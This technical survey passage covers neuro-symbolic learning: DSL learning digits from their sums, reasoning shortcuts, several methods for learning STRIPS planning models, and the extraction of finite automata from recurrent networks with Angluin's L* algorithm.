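
The main obstacle is the size of the search. One Sokoban game with 17 images took 48 hours and 5 gigabytes of memory. The number of atoms the solver must handle grows exponentially with the length of the theory, so Evans and colleagues expected even simple Atari games to be very difficult. The rules also have to be discrete and free of exceptions, so the method cannot model flowing water or actions with random outcomes.

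### Learning digits from their sums

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient descent to learn the symbols and the rules together. Its system, DSL, is trained on pairs of handwritten digit images and their sums, without labels for the individual digits or the rules of addition.

A neural network assigns each of the two images a confidence for each of ten unnamed symbols, and DSL picks the symbol with the highest confidence for each image. The two chosen symbols select a cell in a ten-by-ten table. Each cell has a confidence for every possible sum from 0 to 18, and DSL picks the sum with the highest confidence. During training, it sometimes picks at random instead, so that it tries other possibilities.

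Picking the highest value has no useful gradient, the same difficulty that led Latplan to soften its bits. DSL keeps its choices discrete but adjusts the confidence behind them. It treats the answer as being only as certain as the least certain of the three choices:

$$t=\min(t_1,t_2,t_{\text{table}})$$

The loss is −log *t* if the sum is right and −log(1 − *t*) if it is wrong. Suppose the confidences are 0.9 for the first image, 0.6 for the second and 0.7 for the table cell. Then *t* is 0.6, the smallest of the three, and only the choice for the second image receives a gradient, which raises its confidence if the sum is right and lowers it if the sum is wrong. The least certain choice is not always the wrong one, but the same digits and cells recur in many pairs, so the table and the network can gradually correct each other.

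DSL got 98.8% of the sums right. Three earlier systems that already had the rules of addition scored between 97.2% and 97.9%. DSL still reached 97.9% when it had 20 symbols to choose from and a separate network for each image, and it learned to leave the extra symbols unused.

Daniele and colleagues then kept the trained network, replaced the table with an empty one, and trained the system on subtraction with a single example for each pair of digits. It reached 98.1% accuracy. This is good evidence that the symbols distinguished all ten digits, because a code that worked only for addition would have been little use for subtraction.

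For numbers with several digits, Daniele and colleagues supplied more of the structure. They used one table for the digit to write down and another for a carry with two possible values, and trained DSL on single digits before two-digit numbers. DSL learned both tables perfectly, so all remaining errors came from misread images. Longer sums are more likely to include a misread digit, since adding two 15-digit numbers requires 30 correct readings. Accuracy fell from 95.0% for two-digit numbers to 64.1% for 15-digit numbers and zero for 1,000-digit numbers, although 96.5% of the individual digits in the answers to those longest sums were still right.

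Daniele and colleagues call DSL the first system to learn symbols and rules together from the final answers alone. They exclude the Apperception Engine because it relied on a trained network for images, but it did so only in its digit test, not in Sokoban. They have better reason to be cautious about SATNet, another predecessor, which seemed to learn sudoku from pictures. Later work found that its training had revealed the labels of individual digits, and that its accuracy without them was 0%.

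According to Daniele and colleagues, Embed2Sym finds symbols by clustering a network's latent codes, but people have to supply the rules and the number of symbols. NSIL, which Cunnington, Law and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns both the symbols and the rules. A neural network maps images to symbols while a logic-based learner searches for rules, and each uses the other's latest results.

### Harmless renaming

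Even perfect answers may not determine what the symbols mean. Suppose DSL learns to add only the digits 0, 1 and 2, and its network swaps two labels, so that it gives images of 1 the symbol s2 and images of 2 the symbol s1. The table can compensate:

| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s0** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **s1** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **s2** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

For an image of 1 and an image of 2, the system looks up row s2 and column s1 and answers 3. For two images of 1, it looks up row s2 and column s2 and answers 2. All nine sums are right, and further training on sums would not undo the swap.

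This renaming does no harm, because s1 still stands for exactly one digit. Ten digits allow 3,628,800 such renamings, all of which behave identically. Like Latplan's bits, the symbols aren't labelled with what they stand for, so Daniele and colleagues matched them to digits afterwards by finding the pairing that best fitted the test images.

Sums can also rule out errors worse than renaming the symbols. Adding 0 to each of the ten digits gives ten different results. If the network used one symbol for both 3 and 5, the table would give the same answer for 0 + 3 as for 0 + 5, and one of them would be wrong.

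### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose a system is trained only on whether the sum of two digits is even or odd. It can get every answer right by using one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd ones. These symbols don't distinguish 3 from 5, so they can't be used for ordinary addition. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a learner satisfies the training task with the wrong concepts. Giving the system the correct rule doesn't prevent this, because a network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get the right parity.

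Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, give a precise definition for systems that learn both parts. Let *g* be the true concepts in an input, α(*g*) the symbols that the network assigns to them, β the learned rule and β* the true one. A model fits the training data perfectly if

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta^*(g)\quad\text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

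The model has the intended meaning if α only renames or reorders the concepts and β undoes that change before applying the true rule. Any other model that fits perfectly is a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if a task has no shortcuts that assign each true concept a fixed symbol, it has no shortcuts of any kind, and every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended meaning. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that a model can't gain by spreading its confidence over several symbols. Under these assumptions, one can check whether networks could learn shortcuts by counting a finite set of possibilities. For the parity task with digits from 0 to 4, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the system has to learn it.

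They also tested the systems on both tasks. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, after matching the learned symbols to the digits. The concept bottleneck network is a neural network that has to pass its information through a layer of concepts:

| System | Task | Answers | Digits | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule given | sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Concept bottleneck network | sum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
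| DSL | sum | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepProbLog, rule given | parity | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck network | parity | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| DSL | parity | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

On sums, all three systems found the digits. On parity, they answered almost as accurately but mostly failed to find the digits, even when DeepProbLog had the right rule. Parity answers require only two classes, so DSL can't be faulted for failing to recover ten digits from them. But no one could tell from its parity accuracy alone that its symbols weren't digits.

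A shortcut can be dangerous when the task changes. Bortolotti and colleagues mention a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, since it has to stop for both. If someone then adds a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights in an emergency, an ambulance that makes this mistake might drive into a pedestrian. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, concludes that learning concepts in this way is ill-posed, because many tasks don't contain enough information to determine the concepts.

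### What reduces shortcuts

Labels for the concepts help most, but they may not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck network on parity without ever showing it an even digit followed by an odd one. On such data, a system can get every answer right by coding odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0 and subtracting the second code from the first. They then tested the network on the missing pairs:

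| Extra labels in training | F1 on familiar kinds of pairs | F1 on even before odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digits only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Digits and rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the network had learned a definite rule that was wrong for the new pairs. Digit labels prevented it from merging digits, but it could still learn a rule that worked only for the pairs it had seen.

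Training on several tasks that share the same concepts also removes shortcuts, since the symbols have to work for every task. For example, training on sums as well as parity would force the network to tell 3 from 5. Collecting enough different tasks can be difficult.

Methods that need no labels helped much less. Bortolotti and colleagues tried making the network reconstruct its input, spread its symbols evenly, and give altered versions of an image the same symbol. The last, *contrastive learning*, kept the network from merging digits, but none of the methods brought the symbols or the rules closer to the intended ones. In all the experiments, the network already processed each digit separately, which removes many shortcuts by preventing it from mixing the two images.

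Another approach is to look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and uses a logic solver to list them. A second algorithm adds constraints until the shortcuts are gone. The paper also shows that ruling out confusions between two concepts at a time isn't always enough, because three or more concepts can still be confused in a cycle.

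Suppose a network is trained on pictures of two hands playing rock, paper, scissors. It is given the standard rules, and its only training signal is which hand wins. If it swaps the labels for rock and paper, it gets the winner wrong. But if it labels rock as "paper", paper as "scissors" and scissors as "rock", it still gets every winner right. This rotation is a shortcut because the given rules fix what the names mean. If the system also learned the rules, and its symbols had no names, the same rotation would be a harmless renaming.

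When several concepts fit the data equally well, a system can at least avoid false confidence. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a model should assign them equal probability. One existing method trains several different networks and combines their answers. When Bortolotti and colleagues added this method to a version of DSL with probabilistic logic, the digit score on parity rose from 0.07 to 0.30, but the score for the learned rule fell from 0.50 to 0.36. A person or a language model could also name the symbols afterwards, but naming can't separate 3 from 5 if the network uses one symbol for both.

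### How far the learned models agree

On sums, the symbols learned by DSL and the concept bottleneck network both match the ten digits after renaming, apart from a few misread images, so they also match each other. The task forces this result, whichever network learns it. On parity, the two systems give the same answers on the kinds of pairs they were trained on, but their symbols don't match the digits.

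The Apperception Engine's results vary in a similar way. In the noisy strings, its classes p and q match the original *a* and *b*, so its vocabulary agrees with that of the process that generated the strings. Its best Sokoban theory predicts the same effects of moves as the real game on every map. But for the two sensors, three theories with different hidden objects and predicates gave the same readings, and only the preference for simpler theories decided between them. A different measure of simplicity could have selected another vocabulary.

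The published results for the engine and DSL can't be compared directly, because the experiments gave them different tasks. The systems also represent what they learn differently. The engine produces general rules with variables, while DSL fills in a table. Each cell of the table could be written as a rule, such as "if the symbols are s3 and s5, the answer is 8", but that would give a hundred separate rules and no general principle of addition. They also treat merged symbols differently. The engine's score penalizes large classes directly, whereas DSL's loss depends only on the final answer, so DSL separates two digits only if the task requires it.

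## One planning language learned by transformers and by combinatorial algorithms

Hector Geffner and his colleagues have given several kinds of learner nearly the same problem, which makes the results easier to compare than those of the Apperception Engine and DSL. They hide a STRIPS model, show a learner sequences of actions that follow its rules, such as unstack(A,B) followed by put-down(A), and check how much of the model the learner recovers. Because the inputs are already discrete, these experiments test whether a learner can find the facts behind a series of actions, but not whether it can find them in pictures, as Latplan does.

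### Rules from the shape of a graph

*Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) gave a logic solver only a graph. Each node is a state with no description, and each arrow is a possible action, labelled only with its type. For example, the graph for four blocks has 73 nodes, 240 arrows and three labels, one of which marks every move to the table. The solver had to find objects, predicates and general action rules that produce exactly the given graph.

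Bonet and Geffner first fix the size of the model, including the number of objects, the number of predicates and how many arguments each predicate takes. A program then writes a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a model of that size produces the graph. Some of the formula's true-or-false variables describe the rules, such as whether a certain atom is a precondition of a certain action. Others describe the graph, such as whether an atom is true at node 12. Further constraints require that any two nodes differ in at least one atom and that the graph contain an arrow for every action the rules allow. Bonet and Geffner proved that the formula has a solution exactly when such a model exists, provided that every action in the model occurs at least once.

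Bonet and Geffner tried a random tenth of the 19,050 possible combinations of sizes for the four-block graph. Seventeen had solutions. Seven of these solutions also fitted the graphs for two, three and five blocks, while the tests of the other ten ran out of time or memory. On average, the formulas for the seven had 1.7 million variables and took the solver 24 minutes.

People usually describe this version of Blocksworld with three predicates: clear, ontable and on. One learned model has only two. The first means "x is not clear". The second takes two blocks and means "x is not on y", or "x is not on the table" if both blocks are the same. These predicates don't match the human ones, but the individual atoms do, with true and false swapped. A model of a robot on a grid differs more from the human one, because it represents one coordinate by naming the position and the other by how many bits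 are switched on.

Bonet and Geffner first tried to learn plain bits, without objects or predicates. The smallest sets of bits distinguished all the states but had no useful meaning. They got meaningful symbols only after requiring the same predicates and rules to apply to every object.

### Inventing predicates from action sequences

The solver can only handle graphs with up to a few hundred states. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) replaces it with SIFT, an algorithm that tests one possible predicate at a time. SIFT needs only sequences of actions, but each action has to name all the objects involved.

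Suppose a robot delivers packages and SIFT receives this sequence:

```
pick(box, cell1), move(cell1, cell2), drop(box, cell2), pick(box, cell2)
```

SIFT tests whether there could be a predicate p(x) that changes only when the robot picks up or drops x. It assumes that an effect always changes something, so an action can't make an atom true if it is already true. Two successive actions that affect the same atom must therefore have opposite effects. The actions that affect p(box) are pick, drop, pick. This sequence is consistent if pick makes the atom true and drop makes it false, so SIFT keeps the predicate, which a person would call "held".

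SIFT rejects another possible predicate, one that changes only when the robot picks up x. The only actions that change this predicate are the two picks. The second pick would have to do the opposite of the first, which is impossible because both are the same action.

The test is fast, but there can be very many candidates. In a domain where a robot with grippers carries balls between rooms, there are 16,383 possible two-place predicates. SIFT reduces these to 12 by inferring from the sequences which arguments can refer to the same kind of object. Once it has the predicates, it finds an action's preconditions as the forward-only version of Latplan does, by taking every atom that had the same value every time the action occurred.

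Gösgens and colleagues proved that for every hidden model that meets SIFT's assumption, some finite set of sequences is enough to learn an equivalent model, though the set may have to include information about which sequences pass through the same state. The theorem doesn't provide a way to check whether a given set is enough, so they tested this by experiment. With five random sequences per domain, SIFT's models classified every test sequence correctly in 12 of 14 domains. For the 8-puzzle, five sequences of 200 moves were enough to learn rules that also worked on the 15-puzzle, and the whole experiment took about five minutes. SIFT also processed the 8-puzzle's full graph, with 483,840 arrows, in a little over three hours.

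SIFT usually finds more predicates than the hidden model contains. It found 26 for the 8-puzzle, whose hidden model has two that change. In Blocksworld, one extra predicate means that two blocks touch, without specifying which is on top. The extra predicates are correct but redundant. SIFT keeps every predicate that fits, whereas Bonet and Geffner's solver returns one vocabulary of a given size. Different sizes can give different vocabularies.

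### Actions that name fewer objects

The object names in SIFT's input give it a lot of information. For example, unstack(A,B) includes B only because a STRIPS action must name every object whose atoms it changes. A robot that records its own actions might record only that it lifted A.

*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) introduced SYNTH, which uses the state to work out the objects missing from an action. In a sliding puzzle, for example, the action "up" can be given without any objects. SYNTH identifies them with a chain of descriptions, each of which fits exactly one object: the empty cell, the cell below it, and the tile in that cell. On average, the actions it received included about half the objects that STRIPS requires. Its models passed every test, and learning took at most 28 minutes. SYNTH doesn't invent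 predicates, because it is given the atoms in each state.

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, combined the two methods. Their algorithm SIFT+ invents predicates and uses them to fill in missing objects. In Blocksworld, it receives unstack(A) without the block below and drop() without any block. It first invents a predicate that is true of at most one block at a time. Picking up or unstacking a block makes the predicate true of that block, and stacking or dropping the block makes it false. The predicate means "held", so the block missing from drop() is the one it is true of just before the action. SIFT+ can then learn which block is on which and identify the block missing from unstack(A).

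Gösgens and colleagues proved that SIFT+ can learn an equivalent model if such dependencies don't form a cycle and the robot can always get back to its starting state. The sequences in their experiments named about 55% of the objects, and the learned models passed every test. Learning took seconds or minutes in most domains but 31 hours in one with drivers, trucks and packages. A related algorithm, SYNTH+, can also use some observed predicates. For example, it learned a delivery domain from moves such as "up" when it was also given the robot's position and the grid's layout.

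### A transformer with one head per atom

A *transformer* is a neural network for sequences and the basis of today's large language models. At each position in a sequence, it takes weighted averages of information from other positions. The weights are called *attention*, and each part of the network that computes one set of weights is called an *attention head*.

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible at that point. Each action, such as stack_A_B, was a single token, so the tokens did not show that stack_A_B and stack_A_C shared a block. Unlike SIFT, the networks also received examples of impossible actions, labelled as such.

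One of their networks, the *STRIPS Transformer*, has a separate attention head for each atom. For every action, the head learns three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent whether the action requires the atom, whether it changes the atom, and whether it deletes the atom. To judge the action at position *i*, the head gives each earlier position *j* a score *S*(*i*,*j*). This is the "requires" number of the action at *i* times the "changes" number of the action at *j*. The attention weight is then

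$$w(i,j)=S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1-S(i,k)\bigr)$$

*Stick-breaking attention* treats attention as a stick of length 1. Working backwards from position *i*, it gives each action a share of the remaining stick equal to that action's score. If the most recent action that changed the atom has a score of 1, it gets all that remains, and earlier actions get nothing. This suits STRIPS, where only the last change to an atom matters.

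Suppose the sequence is unstack(A,B), put-down(A), pick-up(A), and the head for handempty is partly trained. Its "requires" number for pick-up(A) is 1. The other numbers are:

| Earlier action | Changes handempty | Weight | Deletes handempty | Weight × deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put-down(A) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| unstack(A,B) | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 |

The last column adds up to 0.16, so the head classifies pick-up(A) as possible. Without put-down(A), the weight of unstack(A,B) would be 0.8 and the total 0.72, so the head would classify it as impossible. The network combines the results from all heads and predicts that an action is impossible if any required atom is missing. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the numbers. Rounding them after training gives a STRIPS model.

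Núñez-Molina and colleagues proved that for every STRIPS model, some setting of these numbers classifies all sequences correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a setting.

### Extracting rules from a standard transformer

The other network is a standard multi-layer transformer, except that it uses stick-breaking attention. Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted a STRIPS model from its predictions, because none of its weights stands for a precondition or an effect and rounding them would not produce rules. Other researchers have extracted finite automata from recurrent networks in much the same way.

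The training sequences include artificial actions. Those at the beginning set the atoms of the starting state, and those at the end each test one atom. For example, test-on(A,B) is possible only if A is on B, and it changes nothing. To predict whether test actions are possible, the network has to keep track of the atoms.

After training, a program cuts each sequence off at every point and adds each test action in turn. The network's predictions give a complete list of the atoms that are true at that point. The program compares the lists before and after each action. An atom is a precondition if it was true at least 95% of the time before the action, and the action's effect on an atom is the most common change to it.

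This method recovers the hidden model's atoms only because people supplied one test action for each one. The network learned when on(A,B) is true, but it didn't have to discover that such an atom would be useful. The test actions also raised accuracy on long sequences from 87.1% to 98.5% in Blocksworld with eight blocks and 100 known starting states.

The STRIPS Transformer is less constrained, because its heads can represent atoms that nobody named. In one learned model, stacking A on B requires two atoms, p80 and p99, that Núñez-Molina and colleagues could not translate, because neither appears in a starting state or a goal. The action also deletes p99, just as it would delete holding(A). p99 and holding(A) may be the same atom, but a match in one action doesn't establish that they match in every state.

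### Short and long sequences

Núñez-Molina and colleagues used five domains, each in a small and a large version. They trained on 100,000 sequences of up to 50 actions, not counting the artificial ones, and tested on sequences of up to 200. For the large maze, the limits were 200 actions in training and 400 in testing. A sequence counted as correct only if the network classified every action in it correctly, so even rare errors made long sequences more likely to be marked incorrect.

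They compared stick-breaking attention with two standard transformers, which use *softmax* attention and encode positions with waves ("sinusoidal") or rotations ("rotary"). The table gives average results for the large versions, in percent. The last three columns show how often a planner found a valid plan with a model extracted from the long test sequences:

| Domain | Test: stick-breaking | Test: sinusoidal | Test: rotary | Plans: stick-breaking | Plans: sinusoidal | Plans: rotary |
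|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.8 | 23.7 | 36.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferry | 99.9 | 25.8 | 53.0 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Sliding puzzle | 99.7 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Maze | 95.8 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistics | 98.7 | 28.1 | 41.2 | 100 | 0 | 32 |

All three networks classified at least 99.4% of the training sequences correctly, but only the one with stick-breaking attention remained accurate on longer ones.

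When the program extracted the models from the short training sequences instead, the planner solved every problem in four domains and 98% of the mazes, whichever network the model came from. The standard networks had learned enough to produce correct rules even though they couldn't process long sequences correctly. A STRIPS rule describes a single step, so a correct rule works equally well at step 5 and step 200. On long sequences, the standard networks' record of which atoms were true presumably became inaccurate, which led the program to derive incorrect rules.

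### When built-in structure helps

One might expect the STRIPS Transformer to learn STRIPS models best, since its parameters correspond directly to preconditions and effects. It did worse in all five large domains. The results below are averages over three training runs, in percent:

| Domain | STRIPS Transformer: test | STRIPS Transformer: plans | Stick-breaking: test | Stick-breaking: plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
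| Blocksworld | 28.6 | 53 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Ferry | 53.8 | 28 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Sliding puzzle | 65.0 | 63 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Maze | 2.1 | 0 | 95.8 | 98 |
| Logistics | 90.2 | 88 | 98.7 | 100 |

The results also varied more between runs. In Blocksworld, the run with the highest training accuracy produced valid plans for 94% of problems, compared with an average of 53%. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions. This fits the low training accuracy, which averaged 54% in Blocksworld, because a network that had memorized its examples would have done well on them. The STRIPS Transformer also performed poorly with fewer than 50,000 sequences, while the stick-breaking network could produce a model that planned perfectly from 1,000.

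In another experiment, the STRIPS form made learning easier. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, trained a network called DIAS on the states before and after each action. DIAS receives the predicates and each action's name, but not the objects involved. It uses gradient descent to identify those objects and fit general STRIPS rules to them. Across 14 domains with ten runs each, it learned an exactly equivalent model in 110 of 140 runs. When Reiter and colleagues let a small neural network predict the effects instead of requiring STRIPS effects, the number fell to 82. The result may differ from that of the STRIPS Transformer because DIAS is given the atoms, so each wrong effect produces a direct error, while the STRIPS Transformer has to infer most atoms from which actions were possible.

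### Gradient descent and a logic solver on the same data

Reiter and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of learner. Balyo and colleagues ran their L1 method, which repeatedly calls a logic solver, on one of DIAS's training sequences for each of 13 domains. L1 found a perfect model in six domains. DIAS had ten runs per domain, each with its own training sequence, and found a perfect model in all ten runs in nine of the 13 domains.

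The difference comes mainly from what L1 can express. For example, it can't express a precondition about an object that the action leaves unchanged, which explains its failures in four domains. A logic solver with a richer rule language might have done as well as DIAS. In five domains, including the sliding puzzle, L1 and every run of DIAS produced models that behaved the same as the original.

Models that behave the same way can look different as files. DIAS adds every precondition that the training data doesn't contradict. Its rules for all 14 domains contained an average of 915 conditions requiring a changeable atom to be false, compared with eight in the originals. A line-by-line comparison of the files would not show that the models are equivalent.

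Noise is a problem for both approaches. When Reiter and colleagues flipped an average of one atom per transition, DIAS no longer recovered an exact model of Blocksworld in any run, although it still succeeded every time in the sliding puzzle and two other domains. SIFT rejects a predicate after a single contradiction, so one wrongly recorded action could eliminate a correct predicate. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a predicate only after several contradictions but haven't tested this. Any system that reads atoms from camera images will make some mistakes, so these learners are not yet ready for such input.

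### Which kind of agreement

All these learners produce STRIPS models or close variants, but people chose that language in advance, so agreement in language is no evidence that the learners converge. The other grades depend on the comparison:

| Learned model, compared with the hidden one | Source of the atoms | Behaviour | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonet and Geffner, Blocksworld | invented | same on the completed tests | different predicates; atoms match if true and false are swapped |
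| SIFT and SIFT+ | invented | same on all tests, except for SIFT in two domains | hidden predicates, sometimes negated, plus redundant ones |
| SYNTH | supplied | same on all tests | supplied |
| Stick-breaking transformer | supplied by test actions | valid plans for nearly all problems | supplied |
| Standard transformers, short sequences | supplied by test actions | valid plans for nearly all problems | supplied |
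| Standard transformers, long sequences | supplied by test actions | mostly invalid or missing plans | supplied |
| STRIPS Transformer | partly invented | varies by domain and run | established only for atoms in starting states and goals |
| DIAS | supplied | same in every run in 9 of 14 domains | supplied |

SIFT provides the best evidence of agreement in vocabulary. Two equivalent models can use different predicates, but according to Gösgens and colleagues, they become identical except for names once each includes every redundant predicate that fits the sequences. Two learners that each choose only some of these predicates might still choose different ones.

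No one has compared SIFT and the transformers on the same data. SIFT's running time grows exponentially with the number of different action names. For the transformers, each name included the blocks involved, which would give 128 names in Blocksworld with eight blocks. SIFT's data also identify the objects each action involves, while the transformers' data show which actions failed. But both approaches recovered the behaviour of Blocksworld, Ferry and the sliding puzzle, so their models should give the same plans in those domains, at least for problems like those in the tests.

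The failures also suggest that the data can matter more than the learner. In Sokoban, a randomly moving player soon pushes blocks into corners, after which the sequence contains little new information. SIFT's models passed only 4% of the tests, and DIAS found an exact model in only two of ten runs. When the researchers added an action for pulling blocks back out, both learners succeeded every time, even though the game had an extra rule to learn.

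## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

Two STRIPS files can look different and still describe the same world. Finite automata avoid this problem because each has a standard form, and two automata behave the same exactly when their standard forms match. Extracting automata from neural networks is therefore a useful way to find out what a network has learned about strings of symbols, or whether two networks have learned the same thing.

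A *recurrent* network reads a string one symbol at a time. Its only memory is a list of real numbers, the *hidden state*, which it updates after each symbol:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$$

After the last symbol, another part of the network uses the hidden state to accept or reject the string. The hidden state often contains hundreds of numbers. Extracting an automaton means finding a small set of states that leads to the same decisions.

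### Automata and their smallest form

A *deterministic finite automaton* has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. One state is the start state, and some states are accepting. The automaton accepts a string if reading it from the start state leads to an accepting state. The accepted strings form the automaton's *language*, and a language is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly its strings.

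This automaton solves the *parity* task, accepting strings with an odd number of ones:

| State | Accepting? | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (start) | no | even | odd |
| odd | yes | odd | even |

On the string 1101, the automaton moves to odd, even, even and odd, so it accepts. A three-state version could have a second "even" state for strings that contain at least two ones. It would accept the same strings, so the third state is redundant.

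The *Myhill–Nerode theorem* identifies which states are redundant. Two strings *u* and *v* are equivalent for a language *L* if no continuation *z* separates them:

$$u\equiv_L v \iff \text{for every } z,\ (uz\in L \iff vz\in L)$$

For parity, 1 and 111 are equivalent, while 1 and 11 are not. Two strings that aren't equivalent can't lead to the same state, because the automaton would then accept the same continuations after both. Every automaton for *L* therefore needs at least one state per class of equivalent strings, and the smallest has exactly one per class. The class also determines whether its state is accepting and which state each symbol leads to, so every regular language has a single smallest automaton, up to renaming the states.

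To compare two automata, a program removes redundant states from both and pairs their start states. It then reads each symbol in both automata and pairs the states they reach. A program may have to try many pairings of atoms, but the start state and the symbols leave only one way to pair states. If the pairing fails, the program can produce a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), checking equivalence takes polynomial time for deterministic automata but is PSPACE-complete for *nondeterministic* ones, which may have several possible next states. This means that nobody knows a fast general method for comparing nondeterministic automata.

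### Learning an automaton with queries

Dana Angluin's algorithm L* (1987) learns the smallest automaton for a regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a string the automaton misclassifies.

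L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a string, each column is a continuation, and a cell contains 1 if the string followed by the continuation belongs to the language. Suppose the language contains every string with an even number of a's and an even number of b's:

1. With only the empty continuation, the empty string gets 1, while a and b both get 0. L* proposes an automaton with two states.
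2. The teacher returns bb, which the automaton wrongly rejects. L* adds b and bb as rows. The strings a and b still have identical rows, but aa belongs to the language and ba doesn't. L* therefore adds the continuation a as a column, and the next automaton has three states.
3. That automaton wrongly accepts bab. After adding this string and its beginnings as rows, L* finds that b and ba have identical rows but behave differently when another b follows. It adds the continuation b, and the table now contains four different rows:

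| String | then nothing | then a | then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row becomes a state, and the automaton is correct. Its four states each record whether the number of a's is even and whether the number of b's is even. L* doesn't separate these two facts, so a planner that needs atoms would have to extract them itself.

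Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, ran a program on this language and obtained the same two counterexamples. They also proved the program correct in Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof. If the language is regular and the teacher answers correctly, L* always finishes with the smallest automaton for that language. Their teacher tested only 500 random strings of ten symbols per equivalence query, so it could have approved a wrong automaton. They proved that any wrong automaton L* returns with such a teacher has too few states.

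### A network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) used a trained network as the teacher. Equivalence queries are hard to answer this way, unlike membership queries, which only require running the network on the string.

To answer them, the program builds a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions. At first, the whole space is one region. The program explores the regions outward from the network's initial hidden state, using the first hidden state that reached each region to determine where its symbols lead. Meanwhile, it follows the same strings through the automaton that L* proposed. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

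- The network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently. The program returns the string to L* as a counterexample.
- Two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton. Because that automaton has no redundant states, some continuation separates the two states. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the program splits it.

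For example, suppose L* has proposed the parity automaton and there is only one region so far. The empty string and the string 1 both lead to that region, but they lead to different states of the automaton. The network rejects the first and accepts the second, as the automaton does, so the program has to split the region. For this first split, the program cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the two hidden states differ most. This creates many regions at once, because with fewer regions the program might approve a very small, wrong automaton. For each later split, it trains a support vector machine to separate the new hidden state from the earlier ones, which adds exactly one region.

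Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ, so each state of the final automaton reflects a distinction that the network makes. The network may also make distinctions that the final automaton misses, because the program stops when the two automata agree, which doesn't prove that either agrees with the network on every string.

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the *Tomita languages*, seven standard regular languages over two symbols, such as the set of strings with no three zeros in a row. For each language, they trained a two-layer GRU with 100 hidden numbers per layer. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the hidden state changes at each step. The method extracted the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds.

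They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. The program extracted and accepted the correct automaton from 36 of them within 30 seconds. Most of the others timed out, but even their unfinished automata usually matched the network on more than 99% of test strings. An older method, which splits every dimension of the hidden state in half in advance, often produced more than 60,000 states from the networks for ten-state languages and hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

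### Errors behind perfect scores

Extraction also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. The three networks below classified all their training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Weiss and colleagues gave each extraction 400 seconds:

| Language | Training strings | A string the network wrongly accepts | Largest automaton reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | `25.net` | 134 states |
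| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere | 20,000 | `aca11` | 118 states |
| Lists in square brackets, without nesting | 20,000 | `[0,F` | 441 states |

The program did not approve an automaton in any of these extractions. For the digits, L* produced the automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. It took another 85 seconds to find the string `aca11`, which showed that the network had learned a different language. Random testing of the email network found no errors in 400 seconds, while the region method found `25.net` within five seconds.

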